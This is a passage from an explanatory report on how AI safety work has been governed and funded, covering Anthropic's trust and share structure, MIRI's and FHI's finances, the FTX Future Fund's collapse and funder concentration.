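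The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. With three directors on each side, the board could tie, and the charter allowed the chief executive to break the tie. For about five months, the trust had a right to a majority of the board but did not have one, because the trustees had not appointed anyone, not because of anything investors did.

The trustees mostly choose their own successors. They serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Zinner notes that they must notify the board's nominating committee of new appointments, but the committee does not get a vote. One of the trust's four board seats needs an additional approval, so the trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors.

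The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that their involvement could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the four current trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. They have experience running and advising large institutions, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

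Trustees also have limited powers once they have elected the directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), in the newsletter Popular AI, notes that the prospectus denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. Both accounts can be true if the trust acts through the directors it elected. loops reports that Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which would give those directors time to object.

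### How shareholders can change the trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an experiment. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the trust gains power. Critics worried that big investors might use this power to remove the trust if it ever cost them money.

For years outsiders could not check the details. The company's charter contained no such override, and converting the Class T shares into ordinary shares required the trust's consent, so loops inferred that the mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Anthropic filed that agreement and an agreement among the founders with its prospectus in October 2026.

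Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree. The employees vote through another new class of shares, Class E, which carries voting rights on only a few matters and no claim on profits. Rijo reports that employees lose these shares if they join a rival.

On this reading, Anthropic has made the trust safer from outside investors but left it exposed to the company's leaders. Anthropic has also given a formal vote to the kind of coalition that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023: a chief executive backed by staff whose wealth depended on the company. Anthropic's employees may care more about the trust than OpenAI's staff cared about their board, and the founders cannot overrule it alone. But the trust is most likely to need protection when it asks founders and employees to accept a loss.

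### What the stock market listing changed

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve special voting rights for the seven founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company listed two months later with five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
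| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

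The trust still elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. The founders have 50.1 per cent of that vote, so they can fill all three seats. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares chose one director. Outside investors therefore lost their only guaranteed seat while they were paying record sums for shares.

The founders can give away nearly all their shares and keep this control. Chief executive Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under agreements the charities cannot revoke. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. Lichtenberg reports that the special share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Directors would then serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each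 year, which makes it harder for a new owner to take over the board quickly.

Anthropic's trust has no expiry date, so it could become the strongest force in the company once the founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, adds that the company has planned for the loss of the Class T share. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the share, the directors would still have to follow the rules on public benefit.

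For now, the founders are also close to the choosing of trustees. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee that gets advance notice of new trustees. The board's safety committee is more independent of the founders, since the trust elected both of its members, Liddell and Narasimhan.

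The listing also eased some investors' conditions. Zinner calculates that Google turned half of its remaining $20 billion of conditional financing into cash by buying about $10 billion of shares in November. The chipmaker AMD did the same with $2.5 billion that had depended on the delivery and installation of its chips. Suppliers' contracts still affect when Anthropic gets money and what happens if it misses a payment, though Zinner found no evidence that suppliers had used their contractual rights to pressure the company.

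### What Anthropic tells its new shareholders

The prospectus warns that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes or elections of directors. It also says the board must balance their financial interests against the company's public purpose, and warns of catastrophic or existential risks from AI.

Anthropic is much less specific about what it would give up for safety. Mowshowitz thought that it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices. A general promise to put the mission first leaves management free to decide what the mission requires. If the directors believe that Anthropic must build self-improving AI or lose to its rivals, they can present almost any acceleration as necessary for the mission.

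It is also unclear who would decide to hold back a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring management to leave that decision to the board. OpenAI's agreement with California is stronger on this point because it names a committee that can stop a release.

### Whether capital and mission support each other

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that commercial success helps their mission. OpenAI says that a more valuable company makes its foundation richer. Anthropic argues that it needs to be at the frontier to study the most capable models and influence how others build them. When trading opened in New York, Dario Amodei said that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

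Anthropic's listing supports part of this argument. Investors put more than $100 billion into shares that gave them little or no power over the company, and the trust kept its seats. Shareholders have become used to such terms. According to data cited by Lichtenberg, 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years.

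Critics see control moving from people with no financial interest to people with a very large one. At OpenAI, the foundation lost its claim to profits above the cap, and its board lost the sole right to declare AGI. At Anthropic, the founders gained a majority of the general vote, and issuing new shares cannot dilute that majority. Together with the employees, they may now also be able to bypass the trust. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company is losing allies from the safety movement that helped create it.

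The histories of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that investors care more about profits than votes. They accepted weak voting rights at both companies, but made OpenAI remove its profit caps once these threatened to cost them money. The founders of a successful company can therefore keep control of it, and investors may not object to safety rules that cost them little. It is harder to know how investors will react when a rule becomes expensive, because Anthropic has raised most of its money while its safety reputation and its sales were growing together.

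The first real test of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a dispute in which directors it elected delayed a major model against the founders' wishes, while Anthropic's share price fell and its employees lost money. For the trust to pass, the trustees would have to re-elect those directors, and the founders and employees would have to leave the trust's powers alone. The appointment of respected directors whom management also likes gives outsiders very little evidence of whether the trust could pass.

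## Safety nonprofits on small and irregular gifts, 2000 to 2021

DeepMind and Anthropic could sell shares to rich backers, but the first nonprofits working on AI risk had only gifts and grants. For years these were small, came at unpredictable times and depended on a few people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, relied on such funding for about 15 years.

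### How irregular income limits an institution

An organisation's runway is how long it can go on paying its costs:

runway = reserves ÷ (monthly costs − assured monthly income)

Suppose a research group has $600,000 in the bank, spends $125,000 a month and receives $50,000 a month from a grant. Its runway is $600,000 ÷ ($125,000 − $50,000) = 8 months. If the grant ended now, its runway would be less than five months.

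With eight months of runway, the group can't safely offer anyone even a one-year contract, and a good candidate may prefer a secure job at a company. Hiring two researchers for a combined $25,000 a month would also cut the runway to six months. A cautious director therefore leaves money in the bank that could have paid for research.

A nonprofit can count on a gift only if the donor has promised it. If a donor has given $300,000 every December but never committed to the next gift, the director has to plan each autumn as if it might not come. Looking for replacement money takes time, and in a small group the person who can best explain the research to donors is often the one doing the research. The group can also apply for grants with a narrow purpose, but then it has to research what the funder wants studied.

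### The Singularity Institute's first donors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the institute's own history, they wanted to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people. Over the next three years, Yudkowsky realised that such an AI would not automatically share human values, and the institute turned to that problem.

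The Atkinses paid Yudkowsky $24,000 a year and let him live rent-free on their property. They stopped in November 2002 because of their own financial troubles. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) told supporters that an earlier donor had given enough for four more months. After that he would live on his savings and then look for a job, although he thought nobody could do the research part-time.

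The institute still had money in its main fund, but Yudkowsky was also a director, and its own rule allowed it to pay him only from gifts earmarked for his fellowship. He expected little from large foundations, because their interests were too narrow, their decisions took months and their committee members were afraid of looking foolish to each other. He hoped to find a rich individual or a small foundation whose founder could decide alone.

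In *The SIAI Voice* (2004), the Singularity Institute asked major donors in May 2004 to match up to $10,000 in gifts for Yudkowsky's fellowship. The campaign raised $35,000 between July and October, according to the encyclopedia article *Singularity Institute* (2011). That was slightly more than the $32,000 a year he had said he needed to replace his pay and free housing.

Peter Thiel, later DeepMind's first big investor, then began to give much larger sums. He matched $100,000 of other donors' gifts in a campaign that ended in February 2006. The institute planned to use the money to hire full-time staff, including another research fellow, and to hold the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford. In May 2007 Thiel backed a $400,000 matching campaign for long-term research, as Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported.

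Matching campaigns also helped the institute keep its status as a public charity. An American public charity generally has to show that enough of its support comes from the public, and most of a very large gift doesn't count towards that share. Small donations therefore let the institute accept more from its main backers.

The institute still relied on very few donors. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's study of its tax filings, found that three donors gave $323,000 in 2007: Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). The institute ran a surplus every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008, but its reserves at the end of that period would not have covered a year's costs.

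According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an intern discovered in November 2009 that a former contractor had stolen $118,803 from the institute. This was nearly a fifth of what the institute took in that year. The institute made the intern its chief compliance officer.

### What the institute dropped or postponed

Lack of money explains only part of what the institute failed to do. In 2001 it started developing Flare, a programming language for building AI, and in 2003 it cancelled the project, a few months after the Atkinses withdrew. The institute's staff told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky had co-founded, that the project ended because Yudkowsky had decided Flare was the wrong problem to solve.

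The institute also postponed its plan to assemble a team to build a safe superhuman AI. Staff told GiveWell that this could cost several million dollars a year once they had the right people and enough theory, but that they were still laying the groundwork. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel.

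Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would let them expand. They said they had no immediate plans for it, though they mentioned better living and working space and a possible panel of experts on subjects such as nutrition. Charities rarely tell a potential donor that they don't need more money, so their answer is good evidence that the institute was short of people and ideas then.

Karnofsky doubted that the institute had the right team and wanted to see achievements that would impress outsiders. His doubts suggest that the institute may have been poor because it had failed to convince donors. Its lack of money may also have made donors harder to convince. Its highest salary was about $80,000, which would have attracted few established AI researchers, and without them the institute had a harder time impressing anyone.

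Money was tighter for the Singularity Institute by the end of 2011. An appeal on the forum LessWrong, *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011), shows how slowly gifts were arriving. The institute finished the year with enough reserves to cover about five months of spending.

The early lack of money may even have been lucky. In 2000 the founders wanted to build superhuman AI and did not yet see how hard it would be to make it safe. If a donor had given them several million dollars then, they would have spent it trying to build it.

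### MIRI's larger grants after 2016

Luke Muehlhauser, who later became a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, took over as executive director of the Singularity Institute in November 2011. He moved it from publicity towards mathematical research. The institute sold the Singularity Summit in December 2012 and changed its name to MIRI the next month.

The figures below come from the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The last column shows the runway in months if no more money came in, calculated by dividing net assets by that year's average monthly spending.

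| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end | Runway without income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.91 million | $0.64 million | $0.44 million | 8 months |
| 2011 | $0.95 million | $0.96 million | $0.43 million | 5 months |
| 2012 | $1.63 million | $1.31 million | $0.75 million | 7 months |
| 2013 | $1.72 million | $0.70 million | $1.78 million | 30 months |
| 2014 | $1.13 million | $0.95 million | $2.19 million | 28 months |
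| 2015 | $1.66 million | $1.65 million | $2.26 million | 16 months |
| 2016 | $2.36 million | $1.76 million | $3.10 million | 21 months |
| 2017 | $5.94 million | $2.12 million | $7.65 million | 43 months |
| 2018 | $5.71 million | $3.66 million | $8.91 million | 29 months |
| 2019 | $4.76 million | $6.05 million | $8.62 million | 17 months |
| 2020 | $7.84 million | $7.72 million | $9.56 million | 15 months |
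| 2021 | $25.56 million | $6.81 million | $29.61 million | 52 months |

MIRI's finances first became secure in 2013, before any large foundation supported it. Its spending nearly halved after it stopped running the Summit, and it recorded about $700,000 from selling assets in 2012 and 2013, probably in large part from the sale of the Summit. But it also lost a source of earned income, since services, mainly the Summit, had provided 30 per cent of its revenue in 2011.

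Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then ran, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. By July 2022 its grants to MIRI had passed $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. People who had grown rich from cryptocurrency also gave large sums. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave $15.6 million and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, gave about $4 million, which together made up about three-quarters of that year's donations.

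MIRI's spending more than quadrupled between 2016 and 2020, and over half of the increase went to pay. The institute could now hire people it could never have afforded before. In 2019 it paid the programmer Edward Kmett $428,513, about 18 times Yudkowsky's original fellowship and nearly three times what Yudkowsky earned that year.

The effect of the extra money is harder for outsiders to judge, because in 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its new research for fear of helping others build dangerous AI. But in late 2020 MIRI announced that it was setting aside most of the research it had started in 2017, because progress had been too slow.

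Large reserves gave MIRI time to change direction. From 2022 to 2024 it took in $5.3 million and spent $18.7 million while moving from technical research towards public warnings and policy. If its reserves had covered only eight months of spending, it would have had to find donors for the new plan before trying it. MIRI still had $15.2 million at the end of 2024 and was raising money again a year later. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee wrote that MIRI wanted donors who would let it try unusual things without exhaustively justifying each one.

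### Seed money in Cambridge and the 2015 grants

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. Tallinn gave about $200,000 to start it, which could pay for planning and grant applications but not for a team of researchers over several years. CSER's founding director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was also the administrator of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's history of FHI, says he worked on the bus between the two cities.

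CSER won research grants and hired its first postdoctoral researchers in 2015. Lack of money probably explains much of the three-year delay, though any new university centre also needs approvals, offices and time to recruit. Tallinn's gift helped mainly by giving the founders an institution with which to approach larger funders.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others founded in 2014, spread its money more widely. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 teams applied for grants. In July FLI awarded 37 of them about $7 million, of which about $1.2 million came from Open Philanthropy. The average grant was about $190,000. The largest, $1.5 million, went to FHI's director, Nick Bostrom, for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. In total, FHI's researchers received $1.8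 million, about a quarter of the money awarded.

A $190,000 grant might pay for a doctoral student or part of a researcher's salary for two or three years. Most recipients already had university jobs, so they could start work without setting up an organisation. But few grants were large enough to create a lasting institution.

Some recipients went on to build institutions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016 with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Nick Bostrom's policy centre opened the same year, but it was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024.

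The grants may have had little to do with Russell's fundraising success, since he had already co-authored the standard AI textbook. A better measure of their effect would be how many of the roughly 260 teams that FLI turned down worked on AI safety anyway.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI began in 2005 as a three-year project with money from the technology author James Martin. Over its first 11 years it received about £4.2 million, with 60 per cent from the Oxford Martin School, 20 per cent from the insurer Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors.

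In the early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they often adapted their work to the available grants. The European Union paid for a project on the ethics of human enhancement. Amlin paid £900,000 for research on the danger of insurers all using the same flawed risk models, which Sandberg considered useful but "not a natural fit". According to a comment he quotes from that time, FHI's output was scattered because it lacked unrestricted money, and private donors might see the less relevant work as a reason not to give. That would have left FHI even more dependent on narrow grants.

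The shortage ended after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. The European Research Council awarded FHI €2 million, and Open Philanthropy granted it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was more than three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given between 2005 and 2016. FHI grew to around 40 staff.

But the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) needed Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy to hire people and handle its money, and the faculty had few administrators. In one case, FHI staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could use a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds. Researchers left, FHI could not replace them, and a large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent. According to FHI's closing statement, the faculty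 decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

On paper, FHI had plenty of runway. The formula assumes that an organisation is free to spend its reserves, and FHI was not.

FHI also shows that an institution may use short contracts for reasons other than a lack of money. It hired people for two or three years and offered extensions to perhaps 30 per cent of them. Bostrom and his colleagues chose to do this because dismissing staff at Oxford was nearly impossible, and short contracts let them take chances on unusual candidates.

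Most of this evidence comes from FHI's side, and the faculty may have had good reasons for the freeze, such as the burden of employing so many people on outside money. Sandberg admits that FHI neglected university politics, made serious mistakes in dealing with other parts of Oxford and failed to reorganise properly as it grew. None of this suggests that FHI lacked donors, and the faculty would not have needed to ban fundraising if FHI had been unable to raise money.

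### Which problems came from a lack of money

| Case | Main cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's fellowship, 2002 | Money that stopped | Strong: Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky both explained it at the time |
| FHI's small team and borrowed topics, before 2015 | Too little money | Fairly strong: a comment from the time blamed it, and FHI grew quickly when large grants arrived |
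| CSER's slow start, 2012 to 2015 | Probably too little money | Weak: setting up a university centre also takes time |
| Flare, cancelled in 2003 | A change of mind | Moderate: staff gave this reason, but eight years later |
| The Singularity Institute's plan for an AI-building team, as of 2011 | Missing theory and people | Fairly strong: staff told GiveWell they had no immediate plans for more money |
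| FHI's decline, 2020 to 2024 | University administration | Strong that money was not the cause, weaker on why the faculty acted |

One FHI team's history supports the last judgement. The Governance of AI Program started in 2017 and became the institute's largest group. In 2021 it left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. It kept working on the same subject and did well while FHI shrank. Interest in AI policy was growing quickly and might have helped the team wherever it worked, but inside the faculty it could not have hired people to meet that demand.

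## Dependence on one or two large donors

One foundation, Open Philanthropy, provided most of the grant money that ended years of scarcity at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Its own money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A second very large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, started giving in 2022 but was bankrupt before the end of the year.

A group that relies on one donor risks that donor going bankrupt or deciding to spend the money on something else. A bankrupt donor stops paying every grantee at once, often halfway through grants they have already budgeted for, and creditors may demand earlier gifts back. A donor with new priorities usually pays what they promised and then doesn't renew, which gives grantees some warning. But other funders may take the withdrawal as a judgement on the work, which they have less reason to do after a bankruptcy.

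### The FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. According to its *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could give up to $1 billion. Even $100 million was more than Open Philanthropy granted for AI safety in all of 2022, though the Future Fund also paid for work on pandemics, economic growth and other causes.

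Its staff wanted to learn how to give away large sums quickly. They gave applicants three weeks and received about 1,700 applications. They also gave more than 100 outsiders grant budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours.

By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). About $20 million of that was for AI. The total had reached $160 million by 1 September, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022). It included $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

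The FTX Foundation's donors were Sam Bankman-Fried, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. The last three all worked for Bankman-Fried's companies, and their fortunes depended on FTX as much as his did, so having four donors gave grantees no extra protection if FTX failed.

The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In their letter, quoted by Fortune (2022), they regretted that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". An unnamed source told Bloomberg News that the fund would never pay about $90 million of the grants it had promised (*Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*). That would be more than half of the $160 million, if the fund promised little after 1 September.

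Individuals had the least protection. Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, counting on a $158,000 grant that the fund had not yet paid. Howcroft reports that Kettnaker's college gave him until 31 January to find other money, and that he left on 1 February. The news organisation ProPublica was in a much better position, having received the first part of a $5 million grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation. It told its staff it would use other resources to finish the work if the rest didn't come.

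A few organisations had turned the money down. Our World in Data, a research site, rejected $7.5 million from the Future Fund after checking the donor, and the research organisation MITRE decided against taking $485,000. Neither has explained why. A lawyer told Bloomberg News that charities could hardly have uncovered the fraud when large professional investors had missed it. That is probably true of most charities, but a charity can still judge how much damage it would suffer if a donor failed. The Centre for Effective Altruism had listed "loss of major donors" as a significant risk in its filings before the collapse.

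### Claims on money that grantees already had

FTX's collapse also threatened grants that the Future Fund had already paid. Under American bankruptcy law, administrators can try to recover payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy and, in some circumstances, in the two years before it. The fund was less than nine months old, so all its grants fell within the two-year period.

Such claims shorten an organisation's runway in a way that its bank balance doesn't show. The research group described earlier had $600,000 in the bank, spent $125,000 a month and had eight months of runway. If FTX had supplied the group's monthly grant and $300,000 of its reserves, the group would have lost the grant and could not safely have spent the $300,000. Its runway would have dropped to less than two and a half months.

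Some grantees stopped spending their grants. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that works on vaccines and pandemic preparedness, received $350,000 from the fund in August 2022. After the collapse, it told Bloomberg News that it had no immediate plans to use the money.

FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. Molly's *FTX Examiner Report* quotes the court examiner's findings that they collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. The $70 million was a small part of what the administrators raised for creditors, which included $884 million from Anthropic shares, according to *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024).

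Effective Ventures, then the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, repaid $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all its FTX money. Effective Ventures also announced, in *EV updates*, that its projects would become independent organisations because the events of the past year had made the drawbacks of a centralised structure clearer. FTX's failure thus helped to break up one of the largest institutions in effective altruism.

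The administrators also looked into the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco. In October 2023 they asked a court for a subpoena about at least $6.5 million that FTX had given the center in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023).

Most grantees had to wait two years to know whether FTX's estate would try to recover their grants. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, the deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, except for grantees who had agreed to extend it and possibly some outside the United States. In January 2026 the estate was still fighting in court over $650,000 that a former employee had directed to 1Day Sooner, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026).

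Several of the larger recipients of FTX funding survived FTX's collapse. Longview directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, four times what the Future Fund had awarded it. Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, had received about $4 million from FTX. It had spent almost all of that by November 2022 and then made deep cuts.

Lightcone also closed the offices it ran for AI safety researchers. In the explanation quoted in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, its head, Oliver Habryka, said he no longer trusted the wider community enough to want to help it grow. He did not cite a lack of money. His doubts about the community had started before FTX collapsed, and the collapse made them much stronger.

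### Good Ventures changes its mind

Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, withdrew from several areas in 2024, although it wasn't running out of money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, increased its total giving by over 50 per cent in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Good Ventures said little publicly about its reasons. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* paraphrases its announcement as saying that it was overstretched and needed to cut back a bit. Pollock also quotes a more specific account from Lightcone, which lost its funding. Lightcone thought Open Philanthropy was avoiding anything that might harm Moskovitz's reputation too much. Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures' money for any organisation that did almost any "rationality community building" (support for the network of people around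 LessWrong who try to reason better), even if this was a small part of the organisation's work.

A rule like that affects more than the activity the donor objects to. Suppose a nonprofit spends 90 per cent of its budget on AI safety research and 10 per cent on community events. If the donor only refused to pay for the events, the nonprofit could fund them from other gifts. Under the rule Lightcone described, it would have to stop the events or lose the donor's support for its research too.

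By late 2024 Lightcone had lost two of its three biggest funders, leaving only the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Lightcone expected to spend $3 million over the next 12 months and had around $200,000 in the bank, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, which would have lasted less than a month without new gifts.

A year later, Lightcone was appealing for another $2 million. habryka (2025) wrote in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* that former funders still thought the organisation cost-effective but were holding back because of "political or institutional constraints". This account is one-sided, and an organisation asking for donations has an obvious reason to say that it didn't lose its last donor through poor work. But the account is plausible and detailed, and it includes a claim that most of Open Philanthropy's own AI safety staff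 thought LessWrong well worth funding.

Moskovitz later returned through Lightcone Commons, which Lightcone launched in July 2026 to let several donors share a panel of evaluators. In the launch post, Lightcone said it expected about $5 million from him for the first round. Lightcone charges donors a platform fee of up to 3 per cent. It expects them to grant $45 million in that round, which could earn it as much as $1.35 million, about two-thirds of what it had been asking for.

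### Funds that shrank or never opened

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund was one of the few places where an individual could apply for a small AI safety grant. According to Manifund, the fund gave $5–6 million in 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, but only $1.2 million in 20 grants in 2025. The fund closed in August 2026.

Losing donors can't be the whole explanation, because the fund had about $3.7 million left, enough for three years of grants at the 2025 rate. About $2.8 million was to go to people who had already applied, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. By 1 November the successor had not published any grants. For applicants, the effect was much the same as if a donor had left, because most of the grants they could once have applied for had disappeared.

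The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. That sum would have made it the fifth-largest funder on Manifund's list for 2025, but Manifund found that the giving did not seem to have happened and that the plan had disappeared from the foundation's website. A nonprofit that had hired people because of the announcement would have been in trouble, though there is no report of any that did.

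### How concentrated the money is

The funder concentration index measures how far a field depends on its largest funders. To calculate it, divide each funder's giving by the total, square the result and add up the squares:

index = (share of funder 1)² + (share of funder 2)² + …

A field with a single funder has an index of 1, and one with ten equal funders has an index of 0.1. Squaring gives large funders much more weight than small ones. The table shows the results of applying the formula to Manifund's list of 1 November 2026.

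| Funder | 2025 giving ($ million) | Share squared | Expected 2026 giving ($ million) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 0.5218 | 1,000 | 0.2916 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0.0182 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 0.0112 | 200 | 0.0117 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 0.0028 | 100 | 0.0029 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | 100 | 0.0029 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 0.0038 | 64 | 0.0012 |
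| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | 45 | 0.0006 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 0.0007 | 40 | 0.0005 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 0.0003 | 20 | 0.0001 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0 | 11 | Under 0.0001 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | – | 10 | Under 0.0001 |
| Manifund | 6 | 0.0001 | 8 | Under 0.0001 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 1.2 | Under 0.0001 | 4 | Under 0.0001 |
| Total | 566.2 | 0.54 | 1,852 | 0.33 |

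Coefficient Giving's share for 2025 was 409 ÷ 566.2, or 72 per cent. The square of that share is 0.52, while the squared shares of all the other funders add up to only 0.02. In 2026 its expected share falls to 54 per cent, even though it plans to give more than twice as much, because the other funders' giving is growing faster.

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. The field had the equivalent of 1.8 such funders in 2025 and can expect 3 in 2026. Part of this improvement depends on Manifund's guess of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation. Without that money, the index for 2026 would be 0.42.

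The table counts funds, but a nonprofit's survival depends on the donors behind those funds. Moskovitz provides $29 million of the grants recommended in SFF's main 2026 round, as well as about $5 million for Lightcone Commons. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving described its expected $1 billion as Good Ventures' money. Adding these sums puts Moskovitz and Tuna's giving at $1,034 million, or 56 per cent of the total, and raises the index from 0.33 to 0.35. If they stopped giving, the other donors would have to multiply their giving by 2.3 to fill the gap.

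Counting by donor instead of by fund may lower the index for 2025. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes that year, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. It has not said how much of that $200 million went to AI. If a fifth of its AI grants also came from other donors, the 2025 index would be between 0.35 and 0.37, depending on how many such donors there were. The field may therefore have depended less on one couple in 2025 than the table suggests, and the apparent improvement in 2026 may partly result from counting funds rather than donors.

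### Do large donors set the agenda?

Researchers have studied this question in older movements. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Megan Ming Francis argued that the Garland Fund, a foundation, used its grants to move the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, from its campaign against racial violence towards education, which she calls "movement capture". In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found that foundations mostly supported the civil rights movement after protests had grown, and favoured professional organisations over grassroots ones. On their account, donors influenced which parts of the movement grew, but did not start or end it.

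The comparison with AI safety is loose, because the NAACP had members and a programme before it received money from the Garland Fund, while many AI safety groups have depended on large donors since they opened. That might make donors' influence stronger, but also harder to detect, because there is often no earlier agenda to compare with the present one.

*Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, argued that the study of existential risk relied too heavily on a "techno-utopian" view of the future that few people share. Cremer and Kemp said that colleagues had disagreed about whether the two of them and their institutions might lose funding if they published the paper. This is evidence that researchers worried about donors' reactions, but it doesn't show that any donor punished Cremer and Kemp, who did publish.

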